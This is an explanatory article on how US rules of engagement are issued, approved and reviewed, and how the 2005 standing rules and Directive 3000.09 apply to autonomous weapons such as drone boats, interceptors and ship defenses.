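# Rules of engagement for autonomous weapons: who sets them, how they are approved and who can review them

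## What rules of engagement are and who issues them

Rules of engagement (ROE) are the orders that tell a military force when, where, against whom and with what it may use force. In the United States, they come from the Secretary of Defense, the civilian head of the Pentagon, and from the commanders below the Secretary. The chapter *Rules of Engagement* in a 2020 Army lawyers' handbook formally defines ROE a little more narrowly, as directives from competent military authority that set the circumstances and limits under which US forces will start or continue combat with other forces they meet.

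ROE are distinct from the law of war (also called the law of armed conflict), the treaties and customs that bind everyone who fights. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians, for example, and no Secretary or general can waive that in an order. ROE can be stricter than the law of war, but they can never allow something it forbids.

The Army chapter divides the purposes of ROE into policy, operational and legal. The policy purpose is to make units in the field act as national leaders want, especially when the units cannot reach them for instructions. A government may put certain targets or weapons off limits because it worries about world opinion or a wider war. The operational purpose is to set the limits within which a commander can carry out a mission. For example, a unit abroad for a training exercise may have orders to use force only in self-defense, so that it does not go beyond training.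 The legal purpose is to keep commanders within domestic and international law, and sometimes within stricter limits. ROE may also repeat an existing ban, such as the one on destroying religious property, so that nobody overlooks it.

ROE can be much more restrictive than the law. The Pentagon's standing instruction on ROE, which the Department of Defense (2023) released in part, contains sample messages about an invented border conflict between two US allies, Purple and Yellow. In the first, US Southern Command orders its forces to stay neutral and to keep at least 50 nautical miles from both coasts. The law of war does not require that distance, and under the law of the sea a coastal state's territorial waters end at 12 nautical miles. The limit is there for political reasons, and a later message cancels it once the fighting dies down, although the law has not changed.

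Officials therefore have a choice about how restrictive to make the rules, and they differ about it. Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026) reports that at a briefing on 2 March 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth promised "No stupid rules of engagement" for the operation against Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, issued the memo about protecting civilians, which a spokesman called a general reminder to the force. Neither the promise nor the memo is itself ROE, and an outsider cannot tell from them what the rules for Iran were.

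### Who decides, who transmits and who drafts

The US chain of command runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense to the combatant commanders, the four-star officers who command operations in a region or a function such as space. The Secretary approves two sets of permanent default rules. The standing rules of engagement (SROE) cover military operations outside US territory and the air and sea defense of the United States. The standing rules for the use of force (SRUF) cover the guarding of military installations anywhere and most land missions inside the country, such as helping civil authorities.

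The released text of the instruction seldom mentions the President. Only the President or the Secretary may authorize US forces to defend foreign forces or foreign nationals, and the President designates the public utilities that troops may protect with deadly force. The instruction assigns nearly all other top-level decisions to the Secretary.

The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, signs and issues both sets of rules. The instruction has the word "Chairman's" in its title, but federal law bars the Chairman from commanding any forces, and the released text gives the Chairman no power to grant a commander's request for different rules. Such requests go "through" the Chairman to the Secretary. The Joint Staff's operations directorate (J-3) keeps the text up to date in coordination with the Secretary's office.

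Below that level, commanders apply the rules and tailor them. The instruction makes commanders at every level responsible for establishing ROE for their own missions, which must comply with the law and with the ROE of the commanders above them. They usually do this through supplemental measures, which are numbered additions that permit or restrict a particular action, weapon or tactic. Some of these measures need approval from higher up. A commander who tightens rules that the Secretary has approved must notify the Secretary through the Chairman as soon as practicable.

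The people who write ROE are mostly operations officers. The instruction treats ROE as an operational matter and assigns the drafting to the operations staff in a crisis. When a headquarters has more time to prepare a plan, the planning staff also has a large part. Military lawyers work with both staffs, but the texts differ on how large their role is. The Army's *Rules of Engagement* credits the instruction with naming the lawyer "principal assistant" to these staffs, while the released 2005 wording is milder, saying that the lawyer "plays a significant role" and assists the operations chief. A headquarters may also set up a small ROE planning cell, which the operations chief runs. The guidance on this work gives no role to engineers or weapon testers, which was natural in 2005, when the readers of ROE were people.

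Some US forces follow rules written by another organization. Marines who guard embassies follow the policies of the department that controls them, if the Secretary of Defense agrees. US troops under the control of a multinational force follow its ROE for the mission if the Secretary orders them to. Navy units under Coast Guard control follow the Coast Guard's policy on warning shots and disabling fire, while Coast Guard ships under Pentagon control follow the Pentagon's rules when they are not enforcing the law. In each case US forces keep their right of self-defense. To know which rules apply to a given weapon, one must first know who controls the unit that operates it.

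### The instruction of 2005

The SROE and SRUF share one document, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Instruction 3121.01B, dated 13 June 2005. Earlier editions of the SROE date from 1994 and January 2000. The 2005 edition cancelled the 2000 edition and a separate instruction on the use of force in counterdrug work inside the United States, and brought the domestic rules into the same document. It also rewrote the section on self-defense. According to the Army lawyers, the new wording makes clear that an individual service member's right of self-defense is not absolute, because a unit commander may limit it.

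The public can read much of the text because John Greenewald, who runs the document archive The Black Vault, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act in June 2022. The Department of Defense released 140 pages on 29 August 2023, withholding passages that it regards as properly classified information on military plans, weapons or operations. The document consists of a short basic instruction and seventeen enclosures, lettered A to Q. Enclosures K and Q list references, and the others divide as follows.

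| Part | Subject | Marking | What the 2023 release blacks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instruction | Scope, roles, procedures | Unclassified | Nothing |
| A | Core SROE: definitions and self-defense | Unclassified, with a Confidential appendix | In the appendix, who may declare a force hostile |
| B, C, D | Operations at sea, in the air and on land | Secret (B, C) or Confidential (D) | Most signs of hostile intent; when aircrews and air defense commanders may fire on an airborne object |
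| E, F, G, H | Space, information operations, evacuations, counterdrug support abroad | Secret or Confidential | Many of the authorities and procedures |
| I | Supplemental measures | Mostly Secret or Confidential | Nearly all the numbered measures |
| J | How staffs develop ROE | Unclassified | Nothing |
| L | Core SRUF | Unclassified | Nothing |
| M, N, O | Missions inside the United States | Secret or Confidential | Parts of the procedures, including signs of an imminent threat at sea |
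| P | How to request mission-specific rules for the use of force | Unclassified | Nothing |

The Pentagon left the core of Enclosure A unclassified so that US officers could show it to allies when they work out common rules. Enclosure L serves the same purpose with American police agencies. Outsiders can therefore read almost all of the general principles, but very little of what turns them into permission to fire in a particular case.

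Two of the gaps in the release matter especially for autonomous weapons. The first is who can declare a force hostile. The release includes the heading of the paragraph on this but not its contents. Once proper authority has declared a force hostile, US units may attack it based on its identity alone, and software is more likely to be able to recognize a type of ship or vehicle than to judge a stranger's intentions. The second gap is the conditions for firing on aircraft. The case for letting a machine fire without waiting for a person is strongest in air defense, because there may be only seconds to act.

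### Whether it is still in force

The instruction is old enough that something may have replaced it. According to its cover, the Joint Staff last confirmed it as current on 18 June 2008. An inventory of directives from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2017) still listed that date. The Army lawyers treated the 2005 edition as the latest one in 2020, and the copy the Pentagon released in 2023 has an empty record of changes, with every page marked as original.

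The evidence for 2026 is thinner. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Instructions* web page, updated on 13 January 2026, lists neither 3121.01B nor a successor between 3110.08G and 3125.01D. This proves little, because the page also lacks the classified directives listed near 3121.01B in the 2017 inventory, which suggests that it omits classified directives. Their *CJCS Notices* page records the cancellation of two other directives in 2024 and none for 3121.01B, but it was last updated in February 2025.

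A new classified edition could replace the 2005 instruction without public notice by cancelling it in its own text, as the 2005 edition did to its predecessor in its second paragraph. There is no public sign that the Pentagon replaced the instruction during 2026, but that does not prove it is still in force. The reasonable working assumption is that the 2005 text still governs. Anyone relying on it for a real operation should ask J-3, and will need the classified version in any case.

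### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The instruction predates the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012. The released text mentions unmanned aircraft once, as something a US aircrew might meet and should tell apart from a crewed aircraft before firing. The blacked-out passages may contain more, though the date makes that unlikely.

The terms for autonomy come from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 version. It classifies weapons by who selects the target and defines selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement.

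A **semi-autonomous weapon** is one that, once activated, is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, rank the ones the operator has chosen and time the shot. The directive's example is the "fire and forget" homing missile. A pilot picks out a ship and launches the missile, which steers itself to that ship. The classification also depends partly on how crews use the missile, because they are supposed to fire it so that the chosen target is probably the only one in view when the seeker switches on. If a crew launched the same missile toward a crowded strait without choosing a ship, it would be hard to call it semi-autonomous.

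An **autonomous weapon** can, once activated, select and engage targets without further operator intervention. The directive names no such system, but the Israeli Harpy fits the definition. It circles over an area, searches for the signals of air defense radars and dives into one that it detects. The people who launch it choose the area and the kind of target, but not the specific radar it attacks.

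An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon** is an autonomous weapon that operators can stop before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive's intended use for it is defending a ship or base against a saturation attack, in which more missiles arrive than a crew could handle one at a time. The usual example is the Navy's Phalanx gun, which in automatic mode detects, tracks and fires on incoming missiles. Its operator can halt the firing but does not have to approve each shot.

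Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on what counts as a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks or flight of aircraft counts, but a model of tank does not. An officer who sends a weapon against the column that a drone filmed ten minutes ago has selected the target. If the order is instead to destroy any tank of a certain model inside a certain area, the weapon selects the target and counts as autonomous under the directive.

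In the second case people have still made a choice, but earlier and in more general terms. They chose the kind of object, the area, the hours of operation and perhaps the degree of certainty required before the software fires. The Secretary of Defense may have approved these settings as part of the ROE, or a combatant commander may have narrowed them. A staff officer may have entered them the night before, and an engineer may have set some of them years earlier while training the software to recognize tanks.

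The directive requires everyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon to follow the applicable ROE, but those rules were written for people. The 2005 instruction reminds commanders that ROE are a tool and "can never substitute for their sound judgment". Once an autonomous weapon has been launched without supervision, no commander can apply that judgment, and what it attacks depends on what people decided beforehand. Who made those decisions, and could the Secretary, the President or Congress find out?

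## What the standing rules allow before anyone asks

The standing rules allow commanders to use force in self-defense and, with some exceptions, any lawful weapons they have for their mission, without requesting approval from higher command. The released text does not mention autonomous weapons by name in either authority, so whether it covers them is a matter of interpretation.

### Any lawful weapon, unless a rule holds it back

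The Department of Defense instruction describes the SROE as "permissive in nature". Commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic available for the mission unless it needs approval from the Secretary or a combatant commander, or an approved supplemental measure restricts it. A staff officer therefore looks only for rules that restrict a weapon or require approval for it.

For an autonomous weapon, the argument runs as follows:

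1. The SROE govern the mission.
2. The weapon is lawful.
3. The weapon is available to the commander.
4. Neither the Secretary nor a combatant commander has reserved the right to approve its use.
5. No supplemental measure in force restricts it.
6. So the commander may use it for the mission without asking for any change to the ROE.

The conclusion is valid, but it covers only the choice of weapon. To attack, a commander still needs a target that the mission's orders allow, or a case of self-defense. A destroyer captain on a peacetime patrol, for example, may not sink a passing frigate just because the destroyer has missiles.

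Critics of autonomous weapons dispute the premise that these weapons are lawful. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) gives their core objection, which is that computers lack the judgment to tell lawful from unlawful targets reliably. Critics also argue that some of these weapons are too unpredictable for general use. But the article's definition of an autonomous weapon includes anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals, and the guns that defend ships at close range, and it is hard to argue that all of those are unlawful everywhere. More often, lawfulness depends on the place, since a radar-homing weapon may be lawful over an empty desert but unlawful beside a civilian airport. Even under the permissive default, the commander has to decide for each mission whether using the weapon is lawful.

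The instruction does not define "available", but the word most naturally means that the unit has the weapon and the Pentagon has cleared it for use. Some weapons already meet that test. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes munitions that the US military has deployed and that can complete an attack on their own once a person fires them. A prototype on loan from a contractor would be a more doubtful case.

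Directive 3000.09 requires senior Pentagon officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. This is unlikely to be the higher approval the instruction refers to, because in the directive's review officials decide whether the military may have the weapon, while the instruction covers its use in an operation. Once a weapon has passed the review, nothing in the released text requires further approval.

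A hidden restriction is harder to rule out. The instruction reserves some quite specific actions for the Secretary, such as intercepting ships at sea or using e-mail for psychological operations, and most of the reserved list is secret. The secret entries are measures 001 to 022, which need the Secretary's approval, and nearly all of measures 100 to 129, which are reserved for the combatant commanders. Two of them, on evacuating foreign nationals and using riot control agents, are mentioned elsewhere in the document.

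The drafters in 2005 may not have written a measure about autonomous weapons, but they left numbers 024 to 099 spare, so a later Secretary could have added one. A measure about something else might also apply. *Unit Self-Defence* (2014), a guest post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, mentions in passing that ROE have terms for observed and unobserved indirect fire. A limit on unobserved fire, written for artillery, could plausibly cover a drone that picks its target where nobody is watching.

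Based on the public text, a commander who has a fielded autonomous weapon can probably use it without an ROE decision about that weapon. A cautious commander may ask anyway, because the instruction allows supplemental measures that expressly authorize something for clarity. But a Secretary who wants to decide on each use has to reserve that decision in advance, or it stays with commanders.

### The opposite default at home

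The SRUF reverse this by requiring the Secretary's approval for any weapon or tactic they do not already approve. The released text approves riot control agents and non-lethal weapons that a unit's service has issued to it, and it treats ordinary firearms as already allowed. It approves no autonomous weapon, so unless a blacked-out passage does, a commander who wants to use one under the SRUF must ask the Secretary.

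The SRUF are also stricter about force in general. Troops may use deadly force only when lesser means have failed or cannot reasonably be used. They may not fire warning shots inside the United States, except to protect Navy vessels. Those shots must come from a rifle or a crew-served weapon (a larger gun that takes more than one person to operate), and the shooters must have passed an approved training program.

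Not every mission inside the country falls under the SRUF, and the Secretary can direct otherwise for most of these.

| Mission | Rules | A weapon the rules do not mention |
|---|---|---|
| Air and sea defense of the United States | SROE | Allowed unless restricted |
| Intercepting ships in US waters | SROE, plus any rules in the Secretary's orders | Allowed unless restricted |
| Defending satellite ground stations in the US against threats from orbit | SROE | Allowed unless restricted |
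| Land defense of the United States | SRUF | Needs the Secretary's approval |
| Helping civil authorities, including in riots and counterdrug work | SRUF | Needs the Secretary's approval |
| Routine protection of US forces inside US territory and waters | SRUF | Needs the Secretary's approval |
| Guarding and policing military installations, at home or abroad | SRUF | Needs the Secretary's approval |

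Troops on loan to another federal agency, such as the Border Patrol, follow rules that the Secretary and that agency approve together.

Whether the SROE or the SRUF apply depends more on the purpose of the mission than on the place. At a US base in the Persian Gulf, protecting the force against attack falls under the SROE, while guarding the gate is a security duty under the SRUF. A commander could therefore have standing permission to use an automatic gun that shoots down rockets but need the Secretary's approval to use a similar gun that covers the entrance.

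The distinction is less clear at home. If an explosive drone heads for a naval base in Virginia, shooting it down could count as air defense of the United States or as routine protection of the base. The released text has no rule for choosing between them. Whoever classifies the mission therefore also decides, perhaps without realizing it, whether the Secretary must approve the weapon.

### Self-defense

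The instruction recognizes four kinds of self-defense. Unit self-defense protects a unit and other US forces nearby, and a unit commander always has the right and the obligation to exercise it. Individual self-defense belongs to each service member, but when members act as part of a unit, it counts as a subset of unit self-defense, so the commander may limit it. National self-defense covers the United States, its forces and, in some circumstances, its citizens and commercial property. Unit commanders may exercise it to the extent authorized in a redacted passage. Collective self-defense protects designated foreign forces or people, and only the President or the Secretary can authorize it.

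All four require a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces or other designated persons or property, or force that directly impedes the mission of US forces. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, or a threat of force to impede the mission. So an act can count as hostile even if it puts nobody's life in danger, which matters for equipment with no crew.

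Whether a threat is imminent depends on all the facts US forces know at the time, and people at any level may make that assessment. The instruction adds that "imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous." *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* (Corn, 2016) dates this sentence to the 2005 edition. Corn, an Army lawyer who had worked on a later draft of the SROE for the Chairman's legal office, links it to the broader doctrine of preemption that the White House adopted in 2002. NATO's much narrower definition requires the need to defend to be "manifest, instant, and overwhelming". Even the instruction's enclosure on counterdrug work abroad is stricter, requiring that hostile action be about to occur.

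The response must also meet the conditions of necessity and proportionality. Necessity begins with a hostile act or a show of hostile intent and lasts only as long as the act or threat continues. Proportionality allows enough force to respond decisively, even if that is more than the attacker used, but no more than the situation requires. When time and circumstances permit, US forces should first give a warning and a chance to withdraw. They may pursue an attacker who keeps up the attack or the threat.

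### When identity is enough

Once a force has been declared hostile, US forces may attack it because of its identity, whereas self-defense has to be a response to what someone does. The declaration can cover a military, a paramilitary group, civilians or terrorists. If a navy has been declared hostile, for example, US forces may attack one of its patrol boats while it is at anchor, though the law of war still protects sailors who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

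Such a declaration has a large effect under the permissive default. Suppose a commander has a fielded autonomous weapon that can recognize a certain class of patrol boat, and no measure restricts the weapon. After the declaration, the ROE may not require anyone to make a further decision before the weapon selects and attacks boats of that class. The official who made the declaration may not have considered autonomous weapons, and the redactions hide what rank that official must hold.

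Commanders can also get close to this result without declaring a force hostile. Corn describes the Marines' orders for the second battle of Fallujah, in Iraq in 2004, which declared no force hostile and limited the Marines to self-defense. But the orders also treated anyone openly carrying arms in the area as showing hostile intent, unless there was evidence to the contrary, and allowed Marines to attack them. The aim was to spare civilians in a city where fighters hid among them, but the effect was to let Marines attack a class of people on sight under the rules for self-defense.

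A rule of that form would be easy to turn into software, because a program can look for the shape of a rifle in a video feed. The exception for contrary evidence would be much harder to program, because no list could cover everything that might count. A Marine might notice, for example, that the armed man is guarding a bakery or is a police officer.

### Drones approaching a ship

Suppose twenty small drones fly toward a US destroyer in international waters. The ship is clearly a unit, and its captain is the unit commander. The difficult questions are whether the drones show hostile intent and whether software may decide that.

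Much in the instruction counts against letting software judge hostile intent. Commanders are to use their "best judgment", drawing on intelligence, political and military factors and what the technology can do. The enclosures on sea and air operations warn that no list of actions will define hostile intent in all cases, and the enclosure on space tells readers not to treat its chart of indicators as a checklist. Before firing on something in the air, US forces should consider whether it might be a civilian aircraft, a defector, a pilot in distress or a hijacked plane. A radar track shows little of this. A program that fires whenever an object's speed, heading and distance pass certain values uses the kind of list that the instruction warns against.

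Still, the released text does not require a person to make a fresh judgment about each target. A captain who switches the ship's defenses to automatic has also judged that, for the next few minutes, anything flying at the ship in a certain way is attacking it. The most defensible reading seems to be that a person must judge hostile intent but may do so in advance for a narrow class of objects. This works well for an incoming missile, which is already a hostile act, but badly for slow drones that might only be filming.

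US practice does not clearly separate harassment from a threat of force. In July 2019 the USS Boxer destroyed an Iranian drone that had approached it in the Strait of Hormuz. *Life, Liberty, and Property?* (Stamper 2021) notes that the United States justified this partly by citing Iran's shooting down of a US drone the month before. In 2020 President Trump told the Navy to destroy Iranian gunboats that "harass" US ships, and said that the existing ROE covered it. Just Security's *Iranian Gunboat Harassment and the Rules of Engagement* examines whether the ROE and international law allowed this. Harassment is not the SROE's test for using force, since a boat can come provocatively close without threatening to use force. If engineers set an automatic defense to fire based on distance alone, it will not distinguish a provocative approach from a threatening one.

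People make these mistakes as well. In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. A year later the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner they had mistaken for an attacking aircraft, killing 290 civilians. Software might have done better in either case, but someone would have had to decide in advance how much risk of shooting down an airliner to accept in order to protect the ship from attack.

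The breadth of the rules may also be a problem in itself. Under the instruction, drafters are to write ROE so that nobody hesitates over whether to use force. Broad permission makes sense for people who are reluctant to fire or unsure whether they may. Software has no such reluctance, so the same permission could lead to more shooting.

### Boarders on a boat with no crew

On 29 August 2022, a support ship of Iran's Revolutionary Guard began towing a US Navy Saildrone Explorer, an unarmed drone boat, in the Persian Gulf. According to Marine Technology News' *Iran Caught Trying to Capture US Navy Sea Drone*, the Navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter, and the Iranians released the boat and left after about four hours. Three days later, an Iranian frigate in the Red Sea took two more Saildrones. Iran held them for eighteen hours before US warships negotiated their release, according to *Iranian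 Seizures Raise Questions About Unmanned Maritime Operations*, Nadimi's (2022) analysis for the Washington Institute. Nadimi argues that such incidents call for clear rules of engagement.

Marine Link's *US drone boats are unmanned and deployed in conflict with Iran* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had confirmed using uncrewed speedboats for patrols in its operations against Iran, the first time it had confirmed their use in a conflict. Such boats can carry out surveillance or suicide attacks. If foreign sailors try to board an armed one, may it defend itself?

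The right of unit self-defense belongs to a unit commander, but the released text does not define "unit". Lin (2016) raised a version of this problem in *Drones and the Standing Rules of Engagement Regarding Self-Defense*. When an air defense radar locks onto a US military aircraft to guide a missile, the aircraft's pilot may have the right to destroy the radar. Lin asked whether the operator of an armed drone has the same right and left the question open.

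One answer is that the drone is a unit. This was easier to argue under the 2000 edition of the SROE, which defined unit self-defense as protecting a "force element", including its personnel. The 2005 edition dropped that phrase. Another answer is that the drone is only property, which the rules protect only if someone has designated it. A third, which fits the text better, is that the unit consists of the people who operate the drone, and the drone is their equipment. On this reading, foreign sailors who seize the drone commit a hostile act, because they are using force to impede the mission of US forces.

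This does not mean that anyone may shoot the boarders. With no crew at risk, there is usually time to warn them, and any force must not exceed what the situation requires. The instruction's appendix on recovering US government property at sea similarly requires the commander on the scene to tell foreign forces taking such property to stop and to insist that they return it. The release blacks out some of the later steps. The appendix treats force that disrupts the recovery of certain US property as a hostile act, but allows only proportionate measures against it.

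International law is also unsettled on whether destroying an uncrewed craft is an "armed attack", the UN Charter's term for what triggers a nation's right of self-defense. After Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk drone in June 2019, President Trump reportedly ordered strikes and then called them off, and the United States is said to have responded with cyber operations instead. In January 2020, the United States told the UN Security Council that the shootdown had been an armed attack. Stamper argues that destroying an uncrewed craft can qualify in some circumstances, even though nobody could have died, but that states have not yet established a common practice. Stamper recommends a non-binding international agreement to lower the risk that one side misjudges how the other will react.

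The United States reads "armed attack" to include any illegal use of force against it, as the Lieber Institute's *Targeting Iranian Spy Ships* explains. This reading makes a forcible response easier to justify than many others would, but the response must still be necessary and proportionate.

The answer could be different inside US waters. The SRUF do not allow deadly force to protect ordinary property, but they do allow it as a last resort to prevent the theft of "inherently dangerous" property, meaning things like explosives and portable missiles that would create an imminent threat to life in the wrong hands. A commander on the scene may classify property this way. So although the SRUF are the stricter set of rules, they more clearly authorize deadly force against people stealing an explosive drone boat than the released text of the SROE does. The weapon used to stop them would still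 need approval under the SRUF or from the Secretary.

### Who commands the boat

The instruction requires a commander to judge whether the boarders are hostile. The Navy's handbook on the law of naval operations does not require a warship's commander or crew to be on board. Cheema and Sarandinaki (2024) defend this view in *The Warship's Remote Operator*, arguing that the old rules about command and crew existed to keep warships under state control and military discipline, and that a remote officer can provide both.

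It can be unclear who commands an uncrewed vessel. In 2023 the Navy sailed two of them, Ranger and Mariner, across the Pacific with operators in California and on a nearby ship. Each also reportedly had a civilian captain on the bridge, with a red button that stopped the vessel and returned it to manual control. Having a civilian captain can make a vessel a naval auxiliary, which may support warships but may not carry out attacks. If the captain can override the military officer in California, it is hard to claim that the officer is in full command. For self-defense under the standing rules of engagement (SROE), the unit commander should be the officer, but the officer may know less about what is happening than the civilian on board.

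Not everyone accepts the US position. Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025), in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, find that international law has no clear rule on whether a remote operator counts as a ship's master. SCSPI, a Chinese research group on the South China Sea, objects in *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules* to classing maritime drones as warships, because the law of the sea convention requires a warship to have an officer in command and a crew under military discipline. China and Iran have defended seizing US drones by arguing that such craft break the rules of navigation and endanger other sailors, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Collision Regulations Need to Be Updated for USVs*.

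These disputes affect whether another country may board the vessel, but they matter less for the ROE, which are US orders to US forces. The Secretary could settle the ROE question now by naming the officer who exercises self-defense for each uncrewed vessel. An international working group on commercial ships has suggested that one person might be responsible for several vessels at the same time. If the Navy adopted that arrangement, one officer might have to judge hostile intent in several places at once, and would be tempted to let the software do it.

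Cheema and Sarandinaki insist that people remain responsible however little control they have at the time. Someone built the vessel, set its limits and launched it. This is a good argument against blaming the machine, but it does not identify which of those people made the judgment that the SROE require of a unit commander.

### An interceptor out of contact

Now suppose the destroyer launches an autonomous interceptor at a drone that has attacked it, and jamming cuts the link. The attack was a hostile act, so the launch was lawful self-defense. The drone then turns for home. Under the SROE, the authority to pursue lasts only while the attacker keeps attacking or threatening. A pilot could see the change and break off, but the captain can no longer call off the interceptor.

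The rules judge self-defense by the facts known to US forces "at the time". Treating the launch as that time is reasonable for a missile that takes twenty seconds to arrive, but for an interceptor that can search for half an hour, it would apply the launch assessment to later events that nobody had assessed. The captain would need to limit the flight to the time and area for which the original judgment is likely to hold. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires an autonomous weapon to break off an engagement or get further input from an operator if it cannot finish within the time and area its commander intended.

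The case is harder if the interceptor loses the first drone and detects another aircraft. The SROE give the right of self-defense to unit commanders and service members, not to the interceptor, so an attack on the second aircraft must fall within what the captain decided before launch. The captain could have made that decision if the aircraft belongs to a declared hostile force. Otherwise, the captain would have had to judge the aircraft's intent before anyone had detected it, and it is hard to see how the instruction could allow that.

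### Should the self-defense rules change?

Corn thinks the self-defense rules rest on the wrong law. They descend from rules the Joint Chiefs issued for the Navy in 1981, largely to protect aircraft carriers from a Soviet first strike. An attack on a carrier is an attack on the nation, so it made sense to borrow from the law on when a nation may use force. Later editions extended the same concepts to every unit and then to individuals. But when bandits attack a platoon handing out food after an earthquake, they are not attacking the United States as a state. Corn argues that the platoon's authority comes from its role as an agent of the government, much like police authority, and that the government may limit it.

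Corn blames the confusion for troops in Iraq and Afghanistan increasingly using "hostile intent" to justify attacks on people who posed no immediate threat. Some units exposed themselves to draw insurgents out and fire on them in self-defense. Corn thinks most of these attacks would have been lawful anyway because the targets were taking part in the fighting, but that the habit could carry over into missions that are not wars.

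Corn's example rule allows deadly force only as a last resort, against violence likely to cause death or grievous injury. He would drop the clause about impeding the mission and the phrase "inherent right and obligation", and would prefer to issue individual and small-unit self-defense rules separately for each mission. He wrote in 2016 that a third revision of the SROE was under way, but the 2005 text still appears to govern.

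Some military lawyers hold that self-defense is a natural right which no order can take away. Corn quotes one group of them who say there is a duty to give young Americans sent into danger rules that protect that right. Others, such as the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein, maintain that all self-defense in international law is national self-defense, and that a unit's response to an attack differs only in scale. A third view, from the guest post on Opinio Juris, is that unit self-defense is a concept in ROE that is based in law but has no independent legal standing.

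There is also a practical dispute over how broad self-defense rules should be. Gaston (2017) cites an investigator who called the way US troops used self-defense and hostile intent "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties in 2011 and 2012. But Gaston also reports that narrower rules can leave soldiers unable to respond to ambiguous threats, and a British soldier warned of more "guys going home in bodybags".

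Although Corn's article is not about autonomous weapons, his argument is stronger for them than for soldiers. A drone boat has no natural right to life, and nobody aboard dies when it sinks. The replies to his argument remain strong when a machine defends a crewed ship, but are much weaker when it defends only itself. Under Corn's wording, nobody could normally use deadly force merely to save an empty boat unless someone had authorized it for the mission.

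He also warns that an unlimited duty of unit self-defense could let a local commander start a conflict, a decision that belongs to the government. Gaston (2019), in *War Powers far from a Hot Battlefield*, treats unit and individual self-defense as a problem of checks on a president's power to make war. Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, asks whether hostilities that a machine begins without human oversight can meet the traditional requirement that a legitimate authority start a war. Under the current SROE, the officer who sets an uncrewed boat to defend itself may be the most senior person to have considered whether it should open fire.

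## Who may approve a supplemental measure, and how one is requested

Commanders adapt the standing rules to a particular mission through supplemental measures. The Department of Defense instruction numbers each measure to show who may approve it. A combatant commander may approve measure 110, for example, which covers riot control agents such as pepper spray. Only the Secretary of Defense may approve measure 009, which lets troops evacuating Americans from a foreign country protect certain foreigners too.

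### The numbers and who controls them

Enclosure I lists the measures by subject. The released version blacks out nearly all of them but leaves many headings and unused numbers visible, which is enough to reconstruct the scheme.

| Numbers | Subject | Who may approve | Usual effect | Numbers visibly unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001–099 | General | The Secretary | Permits | 024–099 |
| 100–199 | General | Combatant commanders, unless the Secretary withholds the measure | Permits | 113, 130–199 |
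| 200–299 | General, including air defense, target acquisition and civilians | Subordinate commanders, unless higher authority withholds the measure | Restricts | 203–240, 260–262, 293–299 |
| 300–399 | Sea | Same as 200–299 | Restricts | 306–311 |
| 400–499 | Air | Same as 200–299 | Restricts | 409–499 |
| 500–599 | Land, including diplomatic security | Same as 200–299 | Restricts | 523–550 |
| 600–699 | Space | Same as 200–299 | None yet | All |

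These levels are defaults. The Secretary can withhold a measure in the 100s from combatant commanders without renumbering it, and a combatant commander can likewise withhold measures numbered 200 and up from subordinates. Establishing who could approve a measure on a given day therefore requires the orders in force as well as the list. Enclosure J also mentions measures that need the President's approval, but no visible heading reserves any for the President alone.

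The instruction is not quite consistent about where the levels begin and end. Its main text describes two types of measure, with 001 to 099 for actions that need the Secretary's approval and 100 to 599 for commanders to limit the use of force. Enclosure I makes 200 to 699 available to "other commanders", meaning those below the combatant commanders. The difference in upper limits probably does not matter. The 600s are for space operations and were still empty in 2005, which may be why the main text omits them.

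The different lower ends matter more, because someone who read only the main text could mistake the 100s for ordinary limits that any commander may impose. The three levels in the table are the better guide. In one of the instruction's sample messages, a task force commander requests authority to use riot control agents under measure 110, which is a permission and not a limit. The heading above the 100s is "Measures Delegated to Combatant Commanders", and Enclosure J also groups 001 to 199 as the measures that need approval from a combatant commander or higher.

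### Why senior officials permit and junior commanders restrict

According to the Army lawyers' chapter *Rules of Engagement*, the measures reserved for the President, the Secretary and the combatant commanders generally grant permission, while all the others restrict. This follows from the permissive default, under which a colonel rarely needs a measure that grants permission but may need one that restricts the units below.

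Commanders may not take an action on the reserved list on their own authority. They need a supplemental measure approved by the Secretary or combatant commander. For example, the standing rules allow US forces to defend Americans during an evacuation, and Measure 009, once the Secretary approves it, allows them to also defend designated citizens of other countries and local employees of the US government. The ambassador helps develop the rules for an evacuation, but the military chain of command has final approval.

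The Army lawyers illustrate restrictive measures with unobserved indirect fire, such as artillery fire at a place that no friendly observer can see. If the combatant commander's rules do not restrict such fire but a task force commander wants to, the task force commander can add the appropriate measure to the task force's own rules. No superior has to approve this, although the Secretary is supposed to receive notice.

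The lower measures mostly restrict what forces may do, but commanders may also use them to expressly authorize an action. One sample message uses measures 249A and 288 to order US forces to keep foreign combatants in sight and warn off intruders, and these orders are closer to tasks than to limits.

The number assigned to a measure on autonomous weapons would matter as much as its wording. If the Secretary reserved their use under 024, the first spare number in the Secretary's series, no commander could use them without the Secretary's approval. If the Secretary instead listed a restriction on them under 203, the first spare number in the series for subordinate commanders, everyone could keep using them until a commander chose to apply the restriction.

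### Whether any measure covers autonomy

The release shows no measure about autonomous weapons, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the release shows hardly any measures. In the two reserved series, the public can read only measure 023, on who approves material for psychological operations. For measures 009 and 110, only the subjects are public.

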